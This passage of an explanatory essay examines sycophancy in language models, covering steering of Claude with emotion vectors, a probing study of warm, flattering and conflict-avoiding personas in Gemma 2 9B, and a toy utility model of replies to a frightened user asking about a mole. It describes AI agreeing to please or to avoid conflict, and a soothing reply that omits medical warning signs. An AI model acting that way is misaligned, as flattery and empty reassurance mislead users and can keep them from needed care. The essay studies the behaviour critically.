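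During a reply, these vectors mainly represent the emotion in the assistant's own words, not the user's feelings. For example, when another user sent a frantic, excited message, the "calm" vector was inactive on the message but active on Claude's measured reply. Adding the "loving" vector therefore makes the assistant sound more affectionate, and agreement seems to increase with the affection. The experiment can't show whether Claude misread the frightened painter or recognized the fear and tried too hard to soothe it. Post-training did shift Claude's emotional tone, but the team didn't repeat this steering test on the base model, so it is unclear whether the link between affection and agreement comes from pretraining.

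In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran a tuned model, Gemma 2 9B, through 948 situations involving social pressure, using a different system prompt for each of three personas. One persona agreed out of warmth, another flattered people to win approval, and the third gave way to avoid conflict. To isolate each persona's effect, they subtracted the activations produced by a neutral prompt in the same situation. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the persona perfectly, but an automated judge that read only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

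Perfect separation isn't surprising, because each persona had its own system prompt, and traces of that prompt's wording would be enough for a probe to tell the personas apart. The researchers therefore removed the personas and wrote situations meant to produce each kind of agreement. Probes trained on these were 96.7% accurate. But the situations also differed in wording, and the paper acknowledges that regularities in the text could explain the result. A text-only baseline of the kind Garg recommends would show how much of the accuracy comes from wording.

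With the neutral prompt, the model's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding persona in 84.7% of situations, although its replies most often resembled the flattering persona's. Jain, Yost and Abdullah suggest that RLHF made conflict avoidance the default by rewarding safe, agreeable replies. But they didn't test the base version of Gemma, so they can't tell whether the default existed before post-training. Even if it didn't, a part of post-training other than RLHF could have created it.

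The comparison also had to match the neutral prompt to one of the three personas, even if it resembled none of them closely. The conflict-avoiding prompt may have changed the activations least, since a cautious character isn't very different from an ordinary careful assistant. The finding suggests something about one tuned model's default style, but it doesn't show why that model agrees with users or how it represents them.

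### How better inference can help or harm

The message "This mole is nothing to worry about, right?" shows how the same inference can lead to a better or a worse answer. Suppose the sender is frightened and wants reassurance but hasn't said so. A model could give one of three replies:

- A plain reply lists the warning signs of skin cancer.
- A kind reply says that most moles are harmless, asks whether this one has changed, and explains when to see a doctor.
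- A soothing reply says only that the mole is nothing to worry about.

Suppose the model chooses the reply with the highest value of

information + *w* · *p* · comfort,

where *p* is the probability it gives to the user wanting reassurance and *w* is the weight it gives to that wish. This is a simpler relative of the formula Murthy and colleagues used for polite speech. The numbers below are invented.

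| Reply | Information | Comfort | *w* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 | *w* = 3, *p* = 0.3 | *w* = 3, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kind | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 | **1.17** | **1.44** | 2.52 |
| Soothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | **2.70** |

Because the sender wants reassurance, a model that raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 has read them more accurately. If *w* is 0.5, this improves the answer, because the model switches from the plain reply to the kind one, which contains nearly the same information and may be easier for a frightened person to act on. If *w* is 3, the same inference makes the answer worse, because the model switches from the kind reply to the soothing one, and the sender may not get the mole checked.

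Preference training could raise *p* by rewarding replies that fit each user, or raise *w* by amplifying judges' preference for soothing replies. A tuned model that gives the soothing reply more often than its base model may therefore have become better at recognizing frightened users. To find out, researchers would have to measure how well each model distinguishes frightened users from curious ones, separately from how it answers them.
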